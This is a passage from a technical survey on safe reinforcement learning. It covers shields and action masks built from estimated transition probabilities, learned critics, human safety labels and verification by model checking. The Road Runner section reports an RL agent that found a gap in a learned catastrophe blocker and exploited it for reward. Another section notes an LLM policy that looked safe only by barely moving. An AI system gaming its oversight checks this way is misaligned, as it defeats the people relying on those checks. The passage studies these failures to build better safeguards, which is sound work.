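An interval MDP is an MDP with an interval for each transition probability. To compute a worst-case mask, the program assumes the most dangerous probabilities the intervals allow. It first gives every possible next state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the riskiest next states, up to their upper bounds. The rest of the risk calculation is the same as in a grid with known transition probabilities. For a best-case mask, the program assigns the remaining probability to the safest next states instead.

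With ten slips in 1,000 tries, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the edge step runs from about 0.5% to 1.7%. If the threshold is 1.5%, the worst-case mask blocks the step and the best-case mask allows it. An oracle mask would also allow it, since the true risk is 1%. As the counts grow, both learned masks approach the oracle mask, except where the true risk exactly equals the threshold. The worst-case mask will probably keep blocking such a move, however much data it has.

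### Robust shielding

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines worst-case intervals with the shield that carries a risk budget. The agent still divides its budget among the possible next states, but the division must stay within the budget under every set of probabilities the intervals allow. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy the shield allows stays within the limit for the whole episode, both during and after training. The researchers set the confidence that this condition holds at 95%. This leaves a 5% chance that misleading data produced intervals that do not contain the true probabilities, in which case the shield could be too loose in every episode.

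With this guarantee, the same budget covers fewer steps. If the slip probability is known exactly, a budget of 5% covers five steps along the icy edge, enough for one crossing. With the 2% upper bound from 600 tries, it covers only two. Covering five steps would require an upper bound of about 1.02%. Because the true value is 1%, getting the bound that low would take more than 600,000 tries and 6,000 falls.

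The researchers avoided this problem by sampling in a simulator. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state, and built shields for two versions each of a media-streaming task, a colour-bomb grid and Pacman. They compared four kinds of shield. One used the true probabilities and another used point estimates. The other two used Clopper-Pearson intervals, one with a known list of possible outcomes and one with only a known minimum probability.

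The point-estimate shield often earned a high reward but frequently broke the safety limit with a small or moderate number of samples. Both interval shields met the limit throughout. They earned less at first, but their reward approached that of the shield that used the true probabilities as the samples increased. In the slippery Pacman maze, the intervals from the smallest samples were so wide that no shield could meet the limit, so training could not begin.

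The experiments test the guarantee only weakly, so the case for the shield depends mainly on the proof. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over three runs. Even if all 45 episodes were safe, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the violation rate would be 6.4%, which is above the 5% limit in the ordinary Pacman maze.

Sampling every action in every state is also impossible for most real robots. In the example grid, taking 20,000 samples of each of the 100 moves would include 160,000 steps into lava. A designer who knew the possible outcomes could skip those moves, but would still have to send the robot along the icy edge thousands of times. The method therefore needs a simulator or records from earlier operation, and the guarantee covers only the environment that produced the data. If the simulated ice is less slippery than the real ice, more samples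 narrow the intervals around the wrong value.

### Updating the shield during training

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that has no such data. It knows which outcomes each move can have but has to learn their probabilities while it trains, starting every episode from the same state. Their program repeats three steps:

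1. It estimates the transition probabilities from all the moves counted so far.
2. It calculates each action's highest possible chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps, and allows the action if that chance is at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest.
3. The agent trains with Q-learning under this shield for 1,000 episodes while the program counts its moves.

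The researchers compared three kinds of estimate. The first is a smoothed point estimate, which adds nine imaginary observations of each possible outcome, so an action with two possible outcomes starts with an estimated 50% chance of each before the agent has moved. The second is the Hoeffding interval, with the accepted error divided among the transitions but not among the updates.

The third method comes from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022). It starts with a wide interval, weighted as if it came from five to ten tries, and averages each end with the real data. The interval can widen again if new data contradicts it, which helps when the environment changes. But the method has no guaranteed error rate, because the interval's width is inversely proportional to the number of tries, while the sampling error shrinks only with the square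 root of that number. After 500 slips in 1,000 tries, an interval that started at roughly 0% to 100% would run from 49.5% to 50.5%. If the true probability were 50%, an interval that narrow would contain it only about a quarter of the time. Brorholt and colleagues still used the worst-case version of this estimate as their default because it needs less data than Hoeffding's, but they did not test Clopper-Pearson.

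They tried 21 settings and repeated each run 100 times. The five environments were:

| Environment | States | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Another plane that changes altitude at random |
| Antlion | 400 | A predator in the middle, with more slips towards it at close range |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Holes between several goals |
| Crossroads | 202 | A rewarding road with a risk of slipping into an unsafe state |
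| Gravity | 2,000 | A gravity well that pulls harder at close range |

In most of the environments, agents with the default shield committed about as many violations during training as agents with an oracle shield computed from the true probabilities. Agents without a shield received a penalty for each violation and were generally less safe. In the gravity environment, their final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, because the rewards near the well outweighed the penalty.

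The first update changed the estimates the most. It also temporarily lowered the reward in three environments, because the new shield allowed a different set of actions and the agent had to adapt. In some cases, the Hoeffding shield never became precise enough to find actions that met the 95% requirement. The smoothed point estimate did worse in the antlion grid, where the agent hardly left the area around the start.

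### How far ahead the shield looks

The number of steps in the risk calculation mattered greatly. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one, then follows its choice for 100 steps. The table shows the final policies for this environment and for the gravity environment, where the agent can earn more by visiting checkpoints closer to the well.

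| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With 75 steps or fewer, the crossroads shield did not change the agent's final policy. With 100 steps, the agent took the safe road every time and gave up nearly half the reward. Most of the danger on the other road must lie near its end, because if it were spread evenly, the risk over the first 75 steps would already be about 32% and the shield would have blocked that road.

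As on the conveyor, the agent can no longer avoid the danger by the time the look-ahead detects it. A look-ahead that covers the whole episode avoids this problem, but it can leave the agent little to do. In the gravity environment, extending the look-ahead from 100 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe episodes by 2.5 percentage points but removed most of the remaining reward. In the aircraft environment, episodes last only 20 steps, so extending the look-ahead beyond 20 steps changed nothing.

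### When caution is not safer

A worst-case shield can also make the agent less safe. In the aircraft environment, the best-case shields led to safer final policies than the worst-case ones. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds a mediocre route and follows it often. The intervals along that route become narrow, while those elsewhere stay wide, so the worst-case calculation rates the familiar route as the safest. The shield then keeps the agent on that route even if there is a safer one it has hardly tried. With the default settings, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes.

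More frequent updates can make this worse. When the program updated the aircraft shield every 250 episodes, 12.9% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe, compared with 7.0% when it updated every 2,000. The antlion results were similar, at 9.7% and 4.0%. This may be because an early update restricts the agent based on very little data. In the gravity environment, however, frequent updates led to no unsafe episodes but almost no reward, while updating every 2,000 episodes left 8.2% unsafe. No schedule was best in every environment, so a designer would have to tune it, which is difficult if the tuning runs can cause harm.

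### The data that a cautious mask blocks

Suppose the agent in the example grid has never walked along the icy edge. The slip probability there could be anything from 0 to 1, so a worst-case mask blocks every edge step. The counts for those steps then stay at zero, and the mask never changes. The mask treats untested moves the same as moves shown to be dangerous, because both have a high upper bound on the slip probability.

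Brorholt and colleagues get around this by letting the agent ignore the shield when it explores. At each step, the agent has a 5% chance of picking at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent tended to stop exploring once the shield had approved one route. This made little difference to the reward in some environments, but in antlion and gravity the agent missed better routes.

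This kind of exploration removes the protection a mask is meant to provide. On the shortest route through the example grid, random moves at this rate would lead the agent into the lava about 7% of the time, even if the floor were dry and the mask perfect. The agent would learn nothing from most of these falls, because the map already shows that moving south from row D leads to lava.

A designer could confine the random choices to actions that the best-case mask allows. The agent would then try the icy edge but never walk straight into lava. It would still fall sometimes while learning. If an edge step had a 10% chance of a slip and the threshold were 2%, three falls in 30 tries would raise the lower bound on the slip probability to about 2.8%, and the best-case mask would block the step from then on. A few falls for each dangerous move may be acceptable for a robot that can be repaired. Where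 one fall is too many, the data has to come from elsewhere, such as a simulator, old records or a similar place where a slip does no harm.

Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with a best-case shield and tightening it over time, or directing exploration towards the actions the agent has tried least. They have not tested either idea.

### Learned models for states too many to list

Counting works only if the agent visits the same states repeatedly. A robot that navigates by camera almost never receives the same image twice, so it needs a model that generalizes. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short description and predicts how that description will change.

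Before each action, the program uses the world model to simulate many futures under the agent's current policy and counts how many contain a violation. If the share is too high, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over. The method is therefore a post-shield. It tests what the agent is likely to do next, whereas the masks above are based on the safest possible behavior after the action.

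The number of simulated futures follows from Hoeffding's inequality. To estimate the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the program needs 738 futures from a perfect model. For a learned model, the theorem requires 2,952 futures and also limits how far the model's predictions may differ from reality in any state. For a look-ahead of 20 steps, this limit is so strict that if the true chance of a slip were 1%, the model would have to predict it to within about 0.025 percentage points. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this accuracy is a strong assumption and may hold only once the agent has explored enough. The backup policy is also reliable only after it has finished learning.

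They tested the shield on three image-based simulated driving tasks and averaged the results over five runs. The comparison agent used the same kind of world model with an adaptive penalty for violations. The shield column gives the range across three versions of the method, which differ in how they penalize unsafe behaviour.

| Task | Violations with shield | Violations with penalty alone | Return with shield | Return with penalty alone |
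|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 9,354–13,937 | 24,996 | 17.3–18.2 | 19.2 |
| Point robot, harder course | 29,720–30,839 | 52,157 | 9.2–10.6 | 15.8 |
| Car | 11,423–14,500 | 28,639 | 5.9–8.9 | 11.2 |

The shield prevented about 40% to 60% of violations, but it still allowed thousands and slowed learning. Without any penalty, the agent kept heading for the hazard while the backup policy kept braking, and the results varied widely between runs. The simplest penalty had the fewest violations in these tests but became unstable when training on the easier course lasted ten times as long.

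### Learned critics

ProSh, the budget shield that needs no model, gets its cost estimates from a critic, a network that learns the lowest expected cost still achievable after each action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected discounted cost is at most

budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. The bound is sensitive to small errors. With a budget of 10 and γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 would allow an expected cost of 30. A designer can start the agent with a smaller budget to leave room for errors, but choosing the size of that margin requires some idea of Δ. Unlike a table of counts, the critic's estimate comes without an interval, so it has the same weakness as a point estimate.

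The researchers tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks with three runs each. It stayed within the cost limit from the beginning on the two speed-limit tasks, but only after a short period of training on the two circling tasks. On the two hardest tasks, where the robot had to reach a goal among hazards, its average cost was around or below the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it. The only algorithm that was consistently safe on those two tasks earned almost no reward.

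## Learning the mask from human safety labels

Sometimes only a person can spot a danger, and they can't write a rule for it. A homeowner can see that a cleaning robot is about to run over a cable or vacuum up an earring, but would struggle to define these dangers in terms of camera pixels. The program then has to learn the mask from the person's judgements, which the designer can collect in three ways.

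| What the person does | When | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks dangerous moves | While the agent acts | The person misses a move or reacts too late |
| Labels moves as safe or unsafe | Between episodes | The program draws the wrong rule from the labels |
| Judges simulated behaviour | Before the agent acts | The simulation differs from reality |

### Blocking moves as they happen

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes live blocking in a gridworld with lava pits. A person watches the agent and cancels any move into lava. The agent stays where it is and receives a reward of −200 or lower. The program adds the cell and action to a table and blocks that move from then on. Once the agent has attempted every unsafe move, the person can stop watching. In the example grid, the person would have to block 12 moves, and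 the last few might take a long time to occur because the penalties teach the agent to stay away from the lava.

The person's knowledge of the grid can be rough. Suppose they can estimate every Q-value to within β, and the mask removes each action whose estimate is more than 2β below the best estimate in that state. Abel and colleagues show that this mask never removes the best action, and that the actions it keeps are worth at most 4β less than the best one. In the example grid, every unsafe move is worth at least 92 less than the best action, so a mask built from estimates within 20 of the true values would block all 12.

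A table can't list every image a camera might produce, so Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, replaced the table with a neural network, the Blocker. A person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would cause a catastrophe. The network learned to imitate the person, then took over the blocking while the game ran at full speed. The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

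In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes, while agents with no oversight had more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by other agents to enter the forbidden zone, including those by an agent trained to seek it out.

Another agent received a large penalty for each catastrophe but was never blocked, and it kept causing them. In Pong, this happened because the agent forgot what it had learned. Once an agent has learned to avoid the zone, it rarely receives the penalty that taught it to do so. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers turned off both learning and random choice, which is another reason to leave the mask on after training.

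Saunders and colleagues chose dangers that a last-moment correction could prevent. The conveyor in the example grid is harder, because the person would have to block the step from A2, three cells before the agent is next to the lava.

### How an agent found a gap

The Blocker was less successful in Road Runner, where an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level and earns more points there than on the second. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of dying for points, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for its pursuer, the Coyote. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the Blocker did not stop the agent. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

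The researchers then checked the 20,000 labelled frames and spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes. After retraining, the death rate fell from 2,000 per million frames to 100, compared with 5,000 without oversight.

### The cost in human hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about four and a half hours.

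A person has to watch for longer when the agent is better at avoiding danger. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The researchers estimated that a person would have to watch Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, for at least a year.

According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), human operators still generally have to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. Its remedy is to give these jobs to a second learning agent and keep the human as a backup.

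### Labels between episodes

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) introduces SABRE, an algorithm that does not need a person to watch the agent live. Between episodes, SABRE selects particular actions for the person to label as safe or unsafe. It can select only from states the agent has visited, but it can include actions the agent has never tried there. At E1, for example, it could request a label for moving east. The label gives the agent outside knowledge that it lacks when exploring alone.

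SABRE starts with a set of candidate rules and discards those that contradict the labels. Suppose the candidate rules for a rover all have the form "slopes are safe up to some limit", and a person has labelled a 10° slope safe and a 30° slope unsafe. The remaining rules all classify slopes below 10° as safe and slopes above 30° as unsafe, but they differ on the slopes in between. If the person then labels a 20° slope safe, the rover can also climb a 15° slope without asking.

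The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It finds the policies that every remaining rule considers safe.
2. Among these, it trains one to reach states where the rules disagree about some action.
3. It runs that policy and asks the person about each disputed action in the states it visited.

At the end, the algorithm trains for the real reward, using only policies that all the remaining rules consider safe. The agent is certain never to take an unsafe action, and with high probability the final policy is close to the best safe one. Halving the permitted loss of reward at least doubles the bound on the number of episodes but adds only a fixed amount to the bound on the number of labels.

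The safety guarantee depends on the true rule being among the candidates and on the agent already knowing a safe policy, such as standing still. If loose gravel is also dangerous and none of the rover's candidate rules cover gravel, they could all label a dangerous slope safe. Bennett and colleagues call this a major limitation.

The experiment met both assumptions. The environment was small, with 21 underlying states, four actions and five steps per episode. The agent could learn the safety rule quickly on a path with low rewards or slowly on one with high rewards. Over 7,000 episodes, SABRE took the low-reward path first, then reached nearly the best return. It took no unsafe actions and needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. An ordinary PPO agent reached a similar return but took many unsafe actions. The results are averages over five runs.

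Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, also track which rules still fit the data, but they make the opposite assumption, that an action is valid until the data rule it out. Their algorithm therefore learns by trying invalid actions. Each attempt reveals the action's exact score, and an invalid action ends the episode. If the score is a weighted sum of d known features, any sensible algorithm makes at most d mistakes. This suits their example of building design, where a mistake is a failed simulation, but in a gridworld with lava and five features, the agent could fall in up to five times.

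Two other recent methods use yes-or-no judgements without asking about every action. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) learns from recorded behaviour that people compared in pairs and labelled safe or unsafe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy the agent runs in training to stay within its cost limits, even though all cost information comes from human judgements.

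### Judging imagined behaviour

A person can also label behaviour that the agent never carried out. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which generates imagined moves from a model of the environment and asks the person to label each one good, unsafe or neutral. It looks for moves whose predicted reward is uncertain, very high or very low, and for moves unlike those it has already generated. Labels on the high-reward moves show where the reward model is wrongly optimistic, and the low-reward moves supply examples of danger. ReQueST learns a reward function instead of a mask, but a designer could build a mask from its predictions of which moves are unsafe.

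The researchers tested ReQueST on a flat square with a goal and a trap. The agent trained in the corner away from the trap, then started the test in the corner near it. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state without visiting one, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, which could get labels only for states the agent had visited, recognized none of the unsafe states, and their agents entered the trap 75% of the time.

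This test was favourable to ReQueST. The researchers wrote the movement model by hand, the questions could place the agent anywhere on the square, and a program given the trap's location answered them. When the agent started in the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the idea with real people. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off. Twenty contractors first spent a total of 160 hours carefully exploring the platform, and a neural network learned to simulate it from their recordings. Contractors then spent ten hours rating simulated clips by drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment.

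The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary learning agent ate all three, but only after more than 900 falls in training, even in the best case. ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer violations, and all of its violations before deployment were mistakes by the contractors. Retraining without the recordings that contained a fall produced a final agent that was about as safe.

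The simulator didn't need examples of falls because the contractors gave the lowest rating to any moment when the agent was too close to the edge. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some tasks have no such warning zone. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go.

DROPJ, a newer method introduced in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), reduces the time people spend answering questions. A person plays for a few minutes inside a learned simulator, where crashes do no harm, then compares pairs of clips and gives a reason for each choice. In one example, a preference counts as 0.75 if the chosen clip is merely better and as 1 if the other clip is unsafe. In tests with real users on a car-racing game, the reasons could make the agent safer but sometimes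 lowered its performance.

### Learning what a written rule refers to

In some tasks, people can state the rule but can't tell the program how to apply it to what the agent sees. A Sudoku player must not repeat a digit in a row, but a program that receives the board as a picture has to read the digits first. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) train a network to do this while the agent learns to play.

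The designer supplies general constraints, such as "a cell can't hold two digits", and a precondition for each action, such as "place a 1 here only if there is no 1 in this row or column". After each move, a person or a checking program reports whether the board breaks the constraints. Nobody has to label the digits, because the network that reads the board can learn them from these reports. If placing a 1 causes a violation, for example, the row or column already contained a 1. A logical circuit built from the constraints gives impossible readings of the board a probability of zero. The mask then blocks every action whose precondition fails under the most likely reading.

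The table compares the method, NSAM, with plain PPO and PLPG, a softer masking method based on Yang and colleagues' probabilistic logic shields. It reports violations as the share of training episodes with at least one violation.

| Task | PPO: reward | PPO: violations | PLPG: reward | PLPG: violations | NSAM: reward | NSAM: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5×5 | −5.2 | 100% | −3.3 | 18.3% | 2.7 | 4.3% |
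| Ten queens | −0.6 | 100% | −1.6 | 98.2% | 1.0 | 1.5% |
| Graph colouring, fourth graph | −2.3 | 100% | −2.1 | 11.2% | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| Sudoku from images, 5×5 | −2.2 | 100% | −1.4 | 53.7% | 0.8 | 2.5% |

The written rules help the program learn from very few examples. After training on a single bad move, NSAM made four related moves less likely, while a penalty method made only that move less likely. But plain PPO had no access to the rules. The designer also has to write them correctly.

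NSAM also needs violations to learn from, and it made most of them early in training, before the network could identify what was on the board. Violations are harmless in a puzzle, but the method would be unsuitable where even one is unacceptable. The mask also ignores the network's confidence. If the network gave a cell a 60% probability of being floor and a 40% probability of being lava, the mask would allow the agent to step there.

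*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) applies a logic shield to behaviours that last several steps, using learned estimates of how safe each behaviour is. In the LogiCity simulator, this led to considerably fewer violations than shielding single actions. The designer must supply the list of behaviours.

### Two missed moves in 3,600

Even a very accurate classifier can allow unsafe actions. A 30×30 grid with four actions per cell has 3,600 state-action pairs. If 5% are unsafe, there are 180 unsafe pairs, and a classifier that misses 1% of them allows about two, though its overall accuracy could still be 99.95%. Accuracy is a poor measure of safety here because a mask that blocked nothing would still classify 95% of the pairs correctly.

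If the classifier misses 1% of unsafe pairs and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches all 180 unsafe pairs is 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16%. To raise that chance to 95%, it could miss only about one unsafe pair in 3,500.

The harm from two gaps depends on the agent. If it used all the allowed moves equally often, it would take one of the two about once in 1,900 moves, or in 5% of 100-move episodes. A reward-seeking agent may take one far more often. Suppose a strip of lava lies between the start and the goal, entering the lava doesn't end the episode, and one of the gaps opens a shortcut through it. Once the agent finds the shortcut, it will use it in nearly every episode. The same thing happened in Road Runner, where dying in an unfamiliar place raised the score.

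Ending the episode with a penalty would make the gap less attractive, but only after the agent had fallen in at least once.

### The price of a cautious threshold

A classifier usually gives each action a probability of being unsafe, and the designer chooses the threshold at which the mask blocks the action. Lowering this threshold blocks more unsafe actions but also more safe ones. The table uses invented error rates for the 30×30 grid to show the trade-off. The last column is the chance that all ten moves through a narrow corridor stay open, if mistakes are independent.

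| Block if the probability is above | Unsafe pairs missed | Safe pairs blocked | Corridor open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 of 180 | 17 of 3,420 | 95% |
| 10% | 1.8 of 180 | 171 of 3,420 | 60% |
| 1% | 0.18 of 180 | 855 of 3,420 | 6% |

When the mask wrongly blocks a safe move, the agent can usually take another route on open floor, but in a corridor one such mistake can make the goal unreachable. Real mistakes are also likely to cluster beside the lava, where safe and unsafe moves look most alike and where the shortest route often runs.

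If the designer can put a number on how bad each kind of mistake is, they can calculate the threshold. Compared with taking a safe step east at D2 in the example grid, being blocked adds two moves, and stepping into lava is as bad as adding 94. Blocking is therefore better when the probability p of lava satisfies 94p > 2, or p above about 2.1%. This works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, and no such number exists for harm that must never happen.

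Saunders and colleagues chose their threshold by trial and error. They recommend starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the task. If a low threshold blocks every action in a state, one version of their Blocker still allows the action it rates least dangerous, much like the fallback in Pranger and Könighofer's tool.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting such thresholds, limits the share of dangers missed. In its simplest form, the designer sets aside 99 unsafe examples not used to train the classifier, and blocks every action that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of them. A new unsafe example from the same source then has at most a 1% chance of being allowed. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the method to robots, and people only have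 to stop a run when it becomes unsafe. The limit no longer holds if the agent learns to seek out situations unlike those in the examples, as the Road Runner agent did.

### When the person is wrong

SABRE assumes that every label is correct, so a single wrong label can cause lasting errors. Suppose the rover's true limit is 20°, but the person labels a 25° slope safe by mistake. SABRE then discards every rule with a limit below 25°, and the remaining rules all classify a 22° slope as safe. SABRE requests labels only where the rules disagree. This reduces the number of labels it needs, but it also means that SABRE never requests a label for the 22° slope and misses the chance to discover the mistake. The rover then tries to climb the slope.

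Having a second person label the moves helps if the two people make different mistakes. If each misses 1% of the unsafe moves independently, and the mask blocks a move when either objects, it allows only 0.01% of the unsafe moves. In the 30×30 grid, the expected number of gaps falls from 1.8 to 0.018. The number of safe moves blocked by mistake roughly doubles. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because two people are likely to overlook the same well-hidden dangers.

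Saunders et al. and Rahtz et al. both looked for labeling mistakes by training the model on all the labels, then checking the labels that differed most from its predictions. This method finds isolated slips with little effort. It is less likely to reveal a danger that the person consistently labels safe, because the model learns the same mistake and its predictions match the labels.

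## Testing whether the masked agent is safe

The designer can find some of a mask's errors by rechecking the labels, but has to test the mask and the agent together to find out whether the remaining errors matter.

### A test procedure

1. Before training, write down the constraint, the safety threshold, the time limit, the number of training runs and the version of the grid.
2. Compare the mask with an oracle mask, move by move.
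3. Train the agent. Count every violation, and record the return and how often the mask or its fallback changes what the agent would have done.
4. Stop the learning, and calculate or estimate the probability that the final policy violates the constraint in an episode.
5. Do the same for several comparison agents, with several training runs of each.
6. Change the grid and test again without retraining.

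The designer should fix the threshold first, because it is easy to find one afterwards that the finished agent happens to meet.

This procedure produces five measures: violations during training, the final policy's violation probability, its return, the rate of intervention, and its return compared with that of an agent under an oracle mask. An agent can do well on any one of them and still be useless or dangerous. The results of Brorholt and colleagues in the gravity environment show how far the measures can diverge:

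| Agent | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Oracle shield | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned shield, updated every 1,000 episodes | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Learned shield, updated every 250 episodes | −2.32 | 0.0% |

Choosing an agent requires measuring both reward and safety, because the agent with no shield earned the most reward and the safest agent achieved nothing. A return above the oracle's can be a sign that an agent is taking forbidden risks, since the agent with no shield earned about 50% more than the agent with the oracle shield.

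An agent can avoid every hazard by hardly moving. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, had five small language models choose the moves in slippery Frozen Lake and calculated each one's exact probability of falling into a hole. Four models had at least a 96% chance of falling. The fifth had no chance of falling, while an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent had an 18% chance. But the fifth model's policy could reach only four cells, none of them the goal. A model that always answered "up" would produce this result, because the agent would push against the top wall and slide back and forth along the top row.

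A learning agent can also stay safe without finishing its task. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in a less slippery Frozen Lake, agents trained without a shield stayed in the safe area near the start and never finished the task, while shielded agents finished it.

The number of violations has to be kept separate from the measure of success, because a score that combines them can hide unsafe behavior. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that under their hidden performance functions, an agent that does nothing may score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

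The rate of intervention is easy to measure with a post-shield because a program can count the replaced actions. A masked agent never chooses a blocked action, so the program has to record the total probability the network would have given the blocked actions without the mask. With the scores used earlier, this was 61% at B6 in the example grid. A low figure can mean that the agent has learned to stay safe or that the mask blocks almost nothing.

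### Comparing the learned mask with the exact one

On a small grid, a program can compare the two masks on every move. It should count the unsafe moves the learned mask allows separately from the safe moves it blocks, because the two mistakes have different effects. The example grid has 88 safe moves and 12 unsafe ones. As in the section on constraints, entering lava ends the episode but has no special penalty. The table shows four learned masks, each with one mistake, and what an agent does after learning the best route its mask allows.

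| Mistake in the mask | Unsafe moves allowed | Safe moves blocked | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows east at E1 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 88 | 99% | Enters the lava on the first move of every episode |
| Allows east at A2 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 88 | 99% | Reaches the goal in eight moves |
| Blocks south at D7 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 88 | 99% | Never reaches the goal |
| Blocks north at B7 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 88 | 99% | Reaches the goal in eight moves |

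All four masks are 99% accurate. The first is fatal because, without the penalty, the agent loses less reward by falling into the lava than by crossing to the goal. The third makes the task impossible because D7 is the only cell from which the agent can safely enter the goal.

The gap at A2 is harmless only while the agent stays away from A2. An untrained agent could wander onto the conveyor, and so could a trained one if the designer moved the goal. A program can detect such gaps by calculating the highest violation probability of any policy that uses only allowed moves, as Heck and colleagues do to check their shields. This probability is 1 for both masks that allow an unsafe move, although only one of the trained agents enters the lava.

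Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of a policy. In Gross (2026), *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, language models write the weights of small neural networks without training them. One network had to drive a taxi on a 5×5 grid and complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. It always met this requirement, although it chose a best action in only 37.9% of states. After a round of corrections raised that share to 98.4%, it failed every time. The original network made mistakes only in states the taxi never reached, but the corrected network made at least one on the taxi's route.

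### How many test episodes are enough

If a test of n episodes has no violations, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the true violation rate, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 15 episodes this is 18%, and for 45 it is 6.4%. The next table lists how many episodes a designer needs to show that the rate is below a given limit.

| Limit on the violation rate | Episodes needed with no violations | Episodes needed with one violation |
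|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The designer has to choose the number of episodes in advance. Otherwise, they could keep testing after each violation until the result looked good enough.

An unsafe agent can easily pass a short test. On the icy edge of the example grid, an agent that crosses along row D falls in 4.9% of episodes. It has a 47% chance of getting through 15 episodes without a fall, and a 10% chance of getting through 45.

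Episodes from different training runs also test different policies. If all 45 test episodes in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* were safe, the 6.4% bound would apply to the average violation rate of its three policies. The bound for each policy, with 15 episodes, would be 18%. If two policies were always safe and the third violated the constraint in 15% of episodes, the chance of seeing no violation in the 45 episodes would be 0.85¹⁵, or about 9%.

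The agent should also behave in the test as it will in use. An unmasked agent with perfect Q-values never falls when exploration is off, but it falls on about one in seven crossings when 10% of its moves are random.

### Calculating the violation probability exactly

On a small grid, the designer can avoid sampling error by using a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an event from a formal model. The calculation has three steps:

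1. The program begins at the start state and looks up the action the policy chooses there under its mask.
2. It adds every state that this action can lead to, and repeats the process until it finds no new states.
3. The policy has now fixed every choice, so only chance remains. The program solves the resulting equations for the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

For the eight-move crossing in the example grid, the program would visit only nine cells. On the icy edge it would return 4.9%, which rules the agent out if the limit is 1%. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) is a practical introduction to Storm, a widely used model checker with a Python interface. Storm also supports interval MDPs, so a designer who has only estimated the slip probabilities can still calculate a worst case.

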